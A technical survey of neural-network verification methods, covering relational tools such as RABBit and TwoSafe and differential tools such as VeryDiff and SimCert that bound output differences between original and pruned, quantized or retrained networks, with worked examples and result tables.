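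Wang and colleagues call an output **globally robust** if any two inputs x and x' in the input space that differ by at most ρ in every coordinate give outputs that differ by at most ε. This is stronger than the usual local robustness, which fixes x to one chosen example. They used such a bound to analyse a simulated car that estimates its distance to the vehicle ahead from a camera image. The network's largest error on the data was 0.0730, and they proved that small changes to any image in the region could add at most 0.0568. The sum is below 0.14, the estimation error that the car's controller can tolerate, but the 0.0730 was not proved to hold for all images in the region.

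**Monotonicity** requires that raising a certain input never lowers the output. Regulators impose it on some credit and insurance scores, which must not fall when a risk factor rises. The input difference z is positive or zero for that factor and zero elsewhere, and the verifier has to show that the output difference is never negative. Even slightly loose bounds can fail to prove this, because the true difference can be zero. *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (2020) instead checks the sign of the gradient over the whole input domain. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity has the same computational complexity as certifying robustness, so the same solvers apply.

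**Robustness to a universal perturbation** concerns one change v that an attacker adds to many inputs x_1, ..., x_k. The verifier bounds how many of them the network still classifies correctly under the worst v. Adding v to both x_i and x_j doesn't change their difference, so the difference entering the first layer is the constant x_j - x_i. This difference can be large because the inputs may be unrelated images.

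### DiffPoly

*Input-Relational Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Banerjee, Xu and Singh, 2024) handles universal perturbations and monotonicity with a method called difference tracking, which computes the difference between two runs at every layer. It does this with an abstract domain called DiffPoly. An abstract domain is a type of enclosure for sets of values, such as intervals or zonotopes, together with rules for passing it through a network. DiffPoly has rules for weights and for activations including ReLU, tanh and sigmoid, and it produces linear constraints that relate the runs to each other.

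RaVeN, the verifier built on DiffPoly, combines the bounds on each run and the bounds on the difference between runs in a linear program. For example, if a neuron can take any value from 0 to 10 in each run, the individual bounds alone allow 0 in one run and 10 in the other. The linear program rules this out if the difference bound keeps the two values within 0.1 of each other. It can also use the fact that both inputs share the same perturbation.

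Constraints for every run at every layer require a lot of computation when there are many runs. RACoon, a successor by two of the same researchers, instead links the runs through the perturbation.

### RABBit: adding branches

RACoon finds a linear lower bound L_i·v + c_i on the margin by which run i classifies its input correctly. If for every allowed v at least one of these bounds is zero or more, no single v fools all the runs. To prove this, RACoon takes a weighted average of the bounds with weights λ_i that are never negative and add up to 1. If the average is never negative, the bounds can't all be negative at once. The smallest value of the average over the allowed perturbations is

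Σ λ_i c_i - ρ‖Σ λ_i L_i‖,

where the norm here adds up the absolute entries of a vector. For example, let v be a single number between -1 and 1, and let the bounds for two runs be 0.5 + v and 0.5 - v. Some v may fool either run, but the average with equal weights is always 0.5, so no v fools both.

RACoon adjusts the weights and the sloped lines at each ReLU by gradient ascent, but it doesn't split any neuron into cases. Suresh, Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational Verification Leaps Forward with RABBit*, add branching in two ways:

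- **Strong bounding** places copies of the network side by side and splits unstable ReLUs in any copy. It then applies RACoon's test in every case, including the constraints from the splits.
- **Strong branching** splits each run separately. It keeps the slopes L_i that RACoon found and uses the splits only to raise the constants c_i.

Strong bounding uses the relation between the runs in every case, but splitting each run multiplies the total number of cases. If three runs are split equally into 4,096 combined cases, each run is divided into only 16 parts, whereas splitting the runs separately would allow about 1,365 parts each.

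RABBit feeds both results into a mixed-integer program. Each unproved run gets a variable, which is 1 if the run is certainly safe and 0 otherwise. For each group of runs that no single v can fool all at once, a constraint requires at least one of the group's variables to be 1. The solver looks for the v that leaves the fewest safe runs.

Suresh and colleagues averaged their results over ten sets of 50 correctly classified images and allowed 50 minutes per set. The table shows the percentage of images that each tool proved safe under the worst shared perturbation, for five of their nine networks.

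| Images and training | ρ | α,β-CROWN | RACoon | Best earlier tool | RABBit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1/255 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 62.2 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10, robust | 5/255 | 53.8 | 51.6 | 55.0 | 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10, robust, larger network | 2/255 | 61.2 | 54.8 | 61.6 | 63.0 |
| MNIST, standard | 0.07 | 83.6 | 60.6 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
| MNIST, robust | 0.15 | 73.0 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 74.6 |

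RABBit beat the best earlier tool by 0.6 to 4.8 points on all nine networks. α,β-CROWN also beat RACoon on all nine, although it treats the 50 runs as unrelated, so branching helped more on these problems than relating the runs. Unlike DiffPoly, RABBit doesn't carry a difference from layer to layer. Suresh and colleagues compared RABBit with RaVeN only on sets of five images, because RaVeN scales poorly with the number of runs.

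### Global robustness with confidence

No classifier that uses more than one class can give the same class to every pair of nearby inputs, because some pairs lie on either side of a border between classes. In 2024, Athavale and colleagues therefore used a global property that requires agreement only if the network classifies x with confidence above a threshold. Their method joins two copies of the network and passes the result to Marabou. It can also check fairness, by letting x and x' differ in a sensitive attribute. On a small network trained on the COMPAS data about reoffending, it proved in 171 minutes that ethnicity never changes a prediction made with confidence above 0.999. It also found a case where ethnicity changed a prediction made with confidence 0.969.

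TwoSafe, which Athavale and colleagues presented in June 2026, replaces the joined copies with VeryDiff's propagation. They also define a weaker, symmetric property, which requires the two predicted classes to agree only if the network is confident about both inputs. If a small change to a picture of a dog turns a 95% confident "dog" into a 60% confident "cat", this violates the original, asymmetric property at a confidence threshold of 80%, but not the symmetric one. The weaker property suits a system that refuses to act on predictions below the threshold, although an attacker can still force such a system to refuse.

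The symmetric property is also easier to prove. At a threshold of 0.9, the top score leads by at least 2.20. A change of class only has to close this lead in the asymmetric case, but in the symmetric case it must also give another class an equal lead, a total swing of 4.39.

### Halo zonotopes

VeryDiff starts with identical forms for the two inputs and a difference of zero. TwoSafe needs forms for x and x' that cover exactly the pairs in which both inputs lie in the region and differ by at most ρ. Take one input with range [0, 1] and ρ = 0.1. Athavale and colleagues show why the obvious choices fail:

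- If both inputs are 0.5 + 0.5e and the difference is a separate 0.1r, the forms contradict each other. They imply x = x', so the analysis is unsound.
- If x and x' have independent symbols and the difference comes from subtracting them, it ranges over [-1, 1], ten times too wide.
- If the inputs have independent symbols and the difference is 0.1r, its bounds are right, but the forms no longer connect it to the inputs. The ReLU rules combine these forms, so this loses precision.
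- If x' is x plus 0.1r, then x' can reach -0.1 and 1.1, outside the region, and the tool may report counterexamples there.

The halo form splits the perturbation evenly between the two inputs:

x = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05s

x' = 0.5 + 0.45e + 0.05t

x' - x = 0.05t - 0.05s.

The shared symbol e sets a common point, and s and t each move one input up to 0.05 away from it. In general, for a range with centre c and half-width h, the coefficients are h - ρ/2 for e and ρ/2 for s and t.

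This covers every allowed pair, because x and x' are always within ρ/2 of some shared point that e can reach. That point is their midpoint, or the nearest value e can reach if the midpoint is too close to the edge. For x = 0.97 and x' = 1, the midpoint is 0.985, but e can reach only 0.95, so the shared point is 0.95, and s = 0.4 and t = 1 give the two inputs.

From there the weight step is d = Wz, and the ReLU rules are the same as VeryDiff's. The paper's example network computes ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 - x2) on [0, 1]. If each input can change by up to 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2. Subtracting the two runs' zonotopes gives a bound of 0.7, and the differential zonotope gives a bound of 0.3.

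TwoSafe checks the property by adapting VeryDiff's linear programs for class agreement. In the adapted programs, one class must have the highest output in the first run and a different class in the second, each by the margin that the threshold requires. If no program has a solution, the property holds. For the asymmetric property, the margin in the second run is zero.

### Splitting and the machine-checked proofs

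TwoSafe halves the range of a symbol e. The inputs range over [0, 0.55] when e is between -1 and 0, and over [0.45, 1] when e is between 0 and 1. These input ranges overlap just enough to cover every pair. Cutting the input range at 0.5 and giving both runs the same half would be unsound here, because a pair such as 0.48 and 0.52 would fall into neither half.

Athavale and colleagues used Isabelle, a proof assistant that checks each step of a proof by computer, to verify two lemmas covering the new parts of their input encoding. The first states that the halo form describes exactly the allowed pairs, and the second that splitting a symbol loses none of them. They proved the linear-program check and the soundness of the whole algorithm only on paper, and rely on VeryDiff's theorem for the propagation. Like that theorem, the lemmas assume exact real numbers.

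### What TwoSafe proved

Each problem had a two-hour time limit. The table gives the lowest confidence threshold at which each method proved global robustness. A lower threshold means a stronger result, and 0.6 was the lowest that Athavale and colleagues tried.

| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | ρ | TwoSafe, asymmetric | TwoSafe, symmetric | 2024 method, either property |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
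| Law school | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Particle jets | 16 | 2 × 40 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 | none |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 6 × 50 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 | none |
| Activity (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 | none |
| Activity (HAR) | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 | none |

On the larger networks, the 2024 method ran out of time or memory or reported spurious counterexamples. Athavale and colleagues say the method was previously limited to 15 ReLUs, although the 2024 paper describes networks of up to 50 neurons.

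Despite the 561 inputs, TwoSafe needed no splits for any HAR proof, and each took under 13 seconds. Training with a penalty on large weights probably helped. The perturbations are small, since 0.01 is 1/200 of the input range of -1 to 1. With a perturbation of 0.01 and a threshold of 0.6, TwoSafe found a genuine counterexample to the symmetric property.

The ACAS Xu result supports the claim about depth, but the property may hold only because no input reaches the required confidence. Verification took up to 168,798 splits, and Athavale and colleagues acknowledge that TwoSafe found no such input. If the five scores stay between -0.5 and 0.5, as they usually do, the highest possible confidence is e/(e + 4), or about 0.40, so the property would apply to no input at a threshold of 0.6.

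### Two networks at once

None of these tools can compare an original network with a modified one without changes. DiffPoly tracks runs of a single network, for which the rule d = Wz is correct. Applying this rule to f and f' on the same input would keep the difference at zero throughout, wrongly implying that any two networks agree. A version for two networks would have to include the term (W' - W)a.

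RABBit bounds each run with its own linear expressions, so it could in principle use different weights in different runs. Suresh and colleagues mention pairs of networks as a possible extension but don't test any. TwoSafe uses VeryDiff's weight rule, which already allows for a weight change, but its algorithm accepts only one network and its properties compare that network with itself. Combining the halo start with two sets of weights would bound f'(x') - f(x), and both terms of the recurrence would contribute to the error.

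## How the tools degrade as the weights diverge

ReluDiff and NeuroDiff got their best results on networks whose weights had changed by about 0.1%. Retraining, heavy pruning and coarse quantization change weights far more, which makes a proof harder in two ways. The two networks differ more, so a fixed ε may no longer hold. The bound also loosens, so a tool may fail even where ε does hold. Most published experiments report only whether a proof succeeded, so they don't separate the two effects. The next three subsections separate them with calculations on examples small enough to solve by hand. These calculations do not come from any published paper.

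### One neuron and a growing weight change

The earlier one-neuron example compared f(x) = ReLU(x) with f'(x) = ReLU(wx) on [-1, 1] for w up to 1.1. If w = 1 + c, the true range of f' - f is [0, c], which widens as the weight change c grows.

The difference entering the pair of neurons is cx, which lies in [-c, c], and both neurons are unstable. ReluDiff's rule, with the tighter upper bound min(Q, U'), bounds the output difference between max(-c, -1) and min(c, 1 + c). Bounding the two outputs separately and subtracting [0, 1] from [0, 1 + c] gives [-1, 1 + c]. The last two columns compare VeryDiff with and without its differential zonotope.

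| c | True range | Intervals, difference | Intervals, separate | Zonotopes, difference | Zonotopes, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | [0, 0.01] | [-0.01, 0.01] | [-1, 1.01] | [-0.01, 0.01] | [-0.505, 0.51] |
| 1 | [0, 1] | [-1, 1] | [-1, 2] | [-1, 1] | [-1, 1.5] |
| 2 | [0, 2] | [-1, 2] | [-1, 3] | [-2, 2] | [-1.5, 2.5] |
| 4 | [0, 4] | [-1, 4] | [-1, 5] | [-4, 4] | [-2.5, 4.5] |

With intervals, the slack in the difference bound (its width beyond the true range) equals c until c reaches 1, then stays at 1, because the original neuron outputs at most 1 and the modified neuron's output can't be more than 1 lower. Separate bounding has a slack of 2 for every c. The difference bound is therefore 100 times narrower at c = 0.01, 1.5 times narrower at c = 1 and only 1.2 times narrower at c = 4.

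Once c exceeds 2, subtracting the two separate zonotopes gives a narrower interval than VeryDiff's difference bound. VeryDiff's band for two unstable neurons depends only on the range of the difference, so it doesn't account for the original neuron's output being at most 1. The difference bound still proves a smaller ε in this example, because ε depends on the end of the interval furthest from zero, which in the last row is 4 for the difference bound and 4.5 for the subtraction.

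### Identical functions with different weights

The difference bound can also become the worse one by every measure. For example, let f(x) = ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x) on [-1, 1], which equals x. Let f' be the same network with its two hidden neurons swapped, so that f'(x) = -ReLU(-x) + ReLU(x). The two functions are identical, so the true difference is 0.

ReluDiff pairs the neurons by position, so it compares a neuron that computes x with one that computes -x. The differences entering the two pairs are -2x and 2x, and both lie in [-2, 2]. All four neurons are unstable with outputs in [0, 1], so each output difference, z1 and z2, lies in [-1, 1]. The output weights change from (1, -1) to (-1, 1), and the weight formula gives

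-z1 + z2 - 2a1 + 2a2, which lies in [-1, 1] + [-1, 1] + [-2, 0] + [0, 2] = [-4, 4].

Bounding each network separately places each output in [-1, 1], so their difference lies in [-2, 2]. With zonotopes, the differential zonotope bounds the difference by [-3, 3], while subtracting one network's zonotope from the other's gives [-1, 1].

Splitting the region at x = 0 makes every neuron stable, and all four methods then return exactly 0. A tool can regain precision by splitting the region when the network has a handful of inputs, but not when it has hundreds.

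### Which weight changes cost the most

The contribution of a single edge shows when difference tracking loses to subtraction. Suppose a and a' each range over an interval of width A, and z over an interval of width Z. Bounding the networks separately gives the edge a width of (|w| + |w'|)A. ReluDiff's formula gives

|w'|Z + |w' - w|A.

If the two weights have the same sign, difference tracking usually gives a narrower interval than separate bounding. With w = 0.5, w' = 0.6, A = 10 and Z = 1, the widths are 11 for separate bounding and 1.6 for ReluDiff. If the tool has no useful bound on z, then Z = 20 and ReluDiff's width rises to 13, which is worse than separate bounding. The mirror-image formula, wz + (w' - w)a', multiplies z by the smaller weight and gives 11. An implementation could therefore pick the better formula for each edge, which is sound as long as it applies one whole formula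 to that edge. The interval for an edge whose weights share a sign would then never be wider than the one from separate bounding.

Pruning an edge sets w' to 0, and both widths become |w|A. Difference tracking gains nothing on that edge, but it loses nothing either.

The bound is worse when a weight changes sign, because the term |w' - w|A then equals (|w| + |w'|)A, which is already the full width from separate bounding, and |w'|Z is added to it. In the swapped network both output edges change sign, so each has width 4 instead of 2. Retraining probably flips the signs of many weights that were close to zero, but this loosens the bound only slightly because the extra term is proportional to |w'|. The bound loosens much more when a large weight changes sign, as happens when the tool has paired the wrong neurons.

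These widths are for plain intervals. Terms in symbolic expressions can cancel across edges, so the resulting bounds may be tighter or looser than the sum of the edge widths.

### Matching neurons first

Swapping the two neurons of f' back would have reduced the weight change to zero and the bound to [0, 0]. A verifier could search for a good neuron order before it starts. The search doesn't have to be proven correct, because every order gives the same function and a poor one only loosens the bound.

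Finding the best order is hard because reordering one layer also rearranges the weights entering the next, so the best order for each layer depends on the others. For a single layer on its own, a standard assignment algorithm could quickly find the best pairing if the mismatch between any two neurons were fixed, such as the total difference between their incoming weights. It would do so even though a layer of 100 neurons has 100! possible orders, about 10^158.

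In a ReLU network, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights also leaves the function unchanged, since ReLU(2y)/2 = ReLU(y). A matching step would have to undo such rescaling as well.

The published algorithms of ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff include neither step and pair neurons by position. This is reasonable for compression, because the modified network starts as a copy of the original and its neurons keep their order through pruning and further training. It is a poor assumption for two networks trained from different random weights, because neurons in the same position have no particular relation to each other.

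Student-teacher training, in which a new network learns to imitate the outputs of an older one, often produces such pairs. Teuber and colleagues list it among the uses of equivalence verification, but none of their benchmarks includes a student network. *SimCert* leaves this kind of compression to future work. Matching would help only if the student had learned roughly the same neurons as its teacher, and a smaller student may not have.

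### Keeping the tighter of two bounds

Both bounds are sound, so the true difference lies in their overlap. A tool that computes both and keeps the tighter endpoint on each side can't do worse than separate bounding in a single pass. In the swapped network, this turns [-4, 4] into [-2, 2]. QEBVerif's interval rules already intersect their result with plain subtraction at every neuron. VeryDiff's check for epsilon-equivalence, as published, uses only the bounds of the differential zonotope. Using both would take little extra work, since VeryDiff already computes the zonotopes for f and f'.

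Numeric bounds are easy to intersect, but symbolic bounds are harder. The intersection of two zonotopes is usually not a zonotope, so a tool has to choose one, keep both, or pass both to a linear program as constraints.

Tools for one network on two inputs, such as RaVeN, also combine the two kinds of bound. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a refinement that directly tightens the bounds on the difference. When a proof fails, its tool, SABRE, picks a pair of neurons and handles positive and negative values of d, the difference entering the pair, as separate cases. If d ranges over [-1, 1], the two sloped planes that bound z, the difference leaving the pair, are 1 apart for every d. After the split, z lies between 0 and d, so the gap shrinks to |d|. SABRE chooses the pair by estimating how much each split would improve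 the final bound, using a dual form of the underlying linear program whose terms it has already computed.

Fukuda and colleagues tested SABRE on 817 problems, including networks for ACAS Xu, digits, colour photographs and traffic signs. SABRE solved more of them than methods that split individual neurons. It is still incomplete, because fixing the sign of d leaves a triangle of possible values rather than a line.

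SABRE compares two runs of a single network, so its weight step has no term for a weight change, but its ReLU step would work unchanged for two networks. ReluDiff, NeuroDiff and VeryDiff split only the input region, and they are weakest when the weights differ most. Splitting on d looks most promising in that case, because d has a wider range and more pairs have a sloped band to tighten.

### What the experiments measured

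The most direct measurement comes from Teuber and colleagues, who pruned rice classifiers by 10% to 90% and plotted how much the differential zonotope sped up VeryDiff against the absolute difference between the two networks' weights. Below a weight difference of 20, the median speedup was more than 100-fold, and some problems ran more than 1,000 times faster. The benefit was greatest for differences below 100 and faded beyond that.

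These thresholds don't carry over to other networks. If the axis adds up the absolute changes of all the weights, as the description suggests, a total of 20 means an average change of about 0.03 in the smallest rice network, which has 580 weights, and about 0.003 in the largest, which has 7,120. In a digit classifier with three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons, an average change of 0.000007 is enough to reach that total. The plot also leaves out every problem that only one version of the tool proved. The property tested is agreement on the predicted class above a confidence threshold, not epsilon-equivalence.

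The share of problems proved follows the same trend. The table's digit and ACAS Xu rows are about epsilon-equivalence, and its rice rows are about class agreement with confidence.

| Networks | Modification | Problems | Proved with the differential zonotope | Proved without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5% to 30% of neurons deleted | 306 | 49% | 49% |
| Digits | 5% of neurons deleted | 701 | 50% | 3.3% |
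| Digits | 21% or 51% of weights removed, retrained | 3,200 | 15% | 3.3% |
| Rice | 10% to 50% of neurons deleted | 640 | 37% | 31% |
| Rice | 10% to 90% of neurons deleted, retrained | 1,152 | 30% | 29% |

On the digits, VeryDiff without difference tracking proves the same small share of cases in both families. With difference tracking, the share falls from 50% for the networks with deleted neurons to 15% for the retrained ones. This is consistent with the weight change affecting difference tracking but not separate bounding. Network size may also contribute to the drop, because the networks with deleted neurons all have two hidden layers of 100, while the retrained family also includes larger networks, which are harder to verify whatever the weight change.

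Difference tracking still helped a great deal on the retrained digit classifiers, so it can remain useful after gradient descent changes the weights. But it added almost nothing on the retrained rice classifiers.

### When the networks really do differ

Some of these proofs fail because the property is false. On the retrained digit problems, VeryDiff found counterexamples for 310, so in at least a tenth of the regions some score differs by 1 or more between the two networks. Another 2,406 problems stayed open, and nobody knows for how many of them the property holds.

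Test accuracy does not predict this degradation. None of the four modified classifiers lost more than 0.09 percentage points of accuracy. The rice networks, a more extreme case, lost 90% of their hidden neurons but recovered to between 92% and 93% accuracy after five epochs of training, close to the original 93%. Two networks can have the same accuracy but quite different output scores, and retraining is meant to restore accuracy, not to reproduce the original network's outputs.

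In the particle-jet benchmark, the true difference between the networks is the main factor, because most of the properties to be proved are false. For networks with four hidden layers of 20 neurons, accuracy stays above 74% when Teuber and colleagues delete 10% or 20% of the neurons, but falls to about 35% when they delete 30%. For networks with two layers of 40 neurons, accuracy stays at about 74.5% until 40% of the neurons are deleted. More training didn't always help. One small network with 20% of its neurons deleted had an accuracy of 74.2% after a tenth of an epoch and 56.4% after a full epoch.

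When a bound only slightly exceeds ε, *SimCert* can still prove that the two networks agree to within ε on some fraction of the input region. It starts from linear bounds like NeuroDiff's. In its example, ε is 0.5 and f' - f lies between -0.03x - 0.40 and -0.09x + 0.45 for x in [-1, 1]. The upper bound reaches 0.54 at x = -1, so a worst-case proof fails. But it exceeds 0.5 only for x below about -0.56, so the outputs differ by at most 0.5 on at least about 78% of the interval.

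This share is hard to compute exactly when there are many inputs, so SimCert treats the inputs as independent random numbers and computes a lower bound on the share. Earlier work used Hoeffding's inequality, which depends only on how widely the inputs range and gives a lower bound of 13.9% in the example. SimCert uses Bernstein's inequality, which also takes the variance into account and gives 23.6%. Both bounds are sound but far below the 78% that direct calculation gives.

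*SimCert* also reports results for a colour-image classifier (CIFAR-10) at four pruning levels. The test varies 30 randomly chosen pixels, and the radius is the largest perturbation for which the proof succeeds, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

| Neurons pruned | ε | Radius, every input (NeuroDiff) | Radius, 99.99% of inputs (SimCert) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
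| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Since ε rises with the pruning level, the table doesn't show how the bound decays at a fixed tolerance. It does show a cost. Between 1% and 10% pruning the tolerance grows almost sevenfold, and yet the provable radius shrinks by a third. The increase at 15% is hard to explain, since the tolerance grows by only a fifth while half as many neurons again have gone. Exempting 0.01% of the region enlarges the radius by 9% to 20%. (The discussion in the paper puts the minimum gain at 15.7%, which its own table contradicts.)

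### Where other methods catch up

VeryDiff's experiments don't show how far the weights must diverge before a general verifier outperforms difference tracking. Teuber and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on the digit networks with 5% of their neurons pruned, but they report no results for it on the retrained digit networks, whose weights had moved furthest. They also ran it on the pruned and retrained jet networks, where VeryDiff still outperformed it even though many of the modified networks had changed a great deal.

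A few results suggest where differential analysis stops being better than bounding each network separately. On ACAS Xu, where splitting the five inputs takes little compute, VeryDiff gained little from its differential zonotope. The clearest measured reversal in this literature is on ACAS Xu at 4 bits, where QEBVerif did worse than separate bounding, though rounding the activations caused much of the gap.

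VeryDiff is also worse than α,β-CROWN at finding counterexamples, which exist for more of the problems as the weights diverge. Someone who expects the modified network to fail should probably start with a tool that searches for attacks.

In principle, the size of the weight change doesn't affect the running time of exact methods, which depends mainly on how many neurons are unstable. They benefit from a small change only if difference bounds are added as extra constraints, as in QEBVerif. So far, exact methods have been too slow for this insensitivity to matter.

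Teuber and colleagues also saw smaller gains from difference tracking on jet and rice networks with four hidden layers than on those with two. Pruning more layers changes more weights in total, which explains part of this. They also suspect the wrapping effect, in which each layer's approximation error becomes part of the next layer's input and grows. They suggest making a network wider rather than deeper if someone plans to verify its compressed version.

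### Networks with different shapes

The formulas pair each neuron with one in the other network, but layers of different widths are easy to align. VeryDiff adds a row of zeros to the narrower layer's weights for each missing neuron, so that neuron always outputs 0. SimCert inserts a zero activation where a neuron was removed and sets the weights around it to those of the original network.

The two conventions give the same bound. Suppose the deleted neuron had output a and outgoing weight w. If f' keeps w, the weight change is 0 and the edge contributes wz = -wa. If f' sets the outgoing weight to 0, the first term disappears and the weight change contributes (0 - w)a = -wa. Either way, the neuron's entire contribution enters the difference, whereas under truncation only about a thousandth of it does.

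ReluDiff and NeuroDiff can both compare a pruned network with the original if the pruned network is first padded with zeros to restore the original structure. *SimCert* overstates the obstacle when it describes the two tools as incompatible with pruning because they assume identical structure, and its own comparison applies NeuroDiff to pruned networks. The zeros must go where the neuron was removed. If a pruning program deletes the first neuron of a layer and someone adds the row of zeros at the end, every remaining neuron is paired with its neighbour in the original network, which is the swapped-neuron problem across a whole layer.

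Unequal depth is a more serious limit. VeryDiff, like ReluDiff, assumes that both networks have the same number of layers. One can lengthen the shorter network by adding a layer that copies the outputs of a ReLU layer. This doesn't change the network's function, because those outputs are never negative and so pass through the added ReLUs unchanged. The formulas then apply, but they lose the advantage of similar weights. The copying layer has a weight of 1 from each neuron to its partner and 0 elsewhere, so it differs greatly from the trained layer it is compared with, unless that layer nearly copies its input.

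Merging works for any two networks with the same input and output dimensions, even if their architectures differ. Kern and colleagues, who build on VeryDiff, claim an advantage for difference tracking only when the networks have the same architecture and similar weights.

### The largest networks

The differential tools have handled fully connected networks with up to about 23 million weights. The weight counts in the table are calculated from the layer sizes and exclude biases.

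| Tool | Largest network | Weights | Modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReluDiff, NeuroDiff | Digits, 4 × 1,024 | 4.0 million | 16-bit truncation |
| QEBVerif (without its exact solver) | Digits, 4 × 1,024 | 4.0 million | 4 to 10 bits |
| VeryDiff | Digits, 3 × 1,024 | 2.9 million | 5% of neurons deleted, or pruned and retrained |
| SimCert, with NeuroDiff for comparison | CIFAR-10, 5 × 2,048 | 23.1 million | 1% to 15% of neurons pruned |

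Teuber and colleagues took their digit classifiers from the NeuroDiff experiments but list the largest as having three hidden layers, so the first and third rows may describe the same architecture. In the last row, only 30 pixels vary, and the results give a radius for each pruning level but no running times or count of solved problems. For comparison, the single-network benchmarks of the 2026 verification competition include networks with up to 138 million parameters.

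### Fine-tuned models and transformers

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further on new data, often leaves the early layers frozen. Difference tracking handles this case well, because z stays exactly 0 until the first layer that changed. If only the output layer changed, the difference is

f'(x) - f(x) = (W' - W)a + (b' - b),

where a is the last hidden layer's output, which is the same in both networks. This is an ordinary network of the same size as f, with the weight change in place of its output weights. Any single-network verifier can bound it directly, so a special tool is unnecessary. If more layers changed, a merged network needs two copies of those layers only.

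Fine-tuning of large models often uses low-rank updates, which restrict the weight change to a product BA. A maps a layer's thousands of activations to a few numbers, and B maps those numbers to the next layer. A low-rank change can be large. If every entry of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix rises by 0.01, the change has rank one, but it can move each neuron's input by up to ten times the largest activation. The low-rank structure could still help a verifier. The term (W' - W)a equals B(Aa), so a tool could give each of the few numbers in Aa its own symbol, as NeuroDiff does for some unstable pairs, and let these symbols cancel in later layers.

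Developers could also train the modified network to be easy to verify. The error recurrence multiplies each layer's weight change by the norms of the later layers, so they could penalise the distance from the original weights, the size of the weights, or both. In the tests on encrypted networks and on global robustness, penalising large weights gave good bounds. Teuber and colleagues retrained their networks to recover accuracy, but they mention no penalty for moving away from the original weights.

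Verifying transformers, the architecture behind large language models, requires new bounding rules as well as more computing power. Their attention layers multiply activations by each other, as LSTM gates do, and DiffRNN's bounds on such products loosened quickly. *SimCert* lists transformers as future work.

Formal equivalence checks for large models test whether two implementations of the same model compute the same thing. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) covers versions of a model written in different software frameworks. It also describes related tools that check whether a model split across many machines still performs the same computation, some of them by applying algebraic rules that turn one program into the other. One testing tool, TTrace, lines up the intermediate results of two runs and uses a tolerance to separate bugs from rounding errors. This resembles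 the pairing of neurons in differential verification, but it provides evidence only for the inputs tested. An algebraic proof of equivalence cannot succeed for a fine-tuned model and its original, because their weights define different functions.
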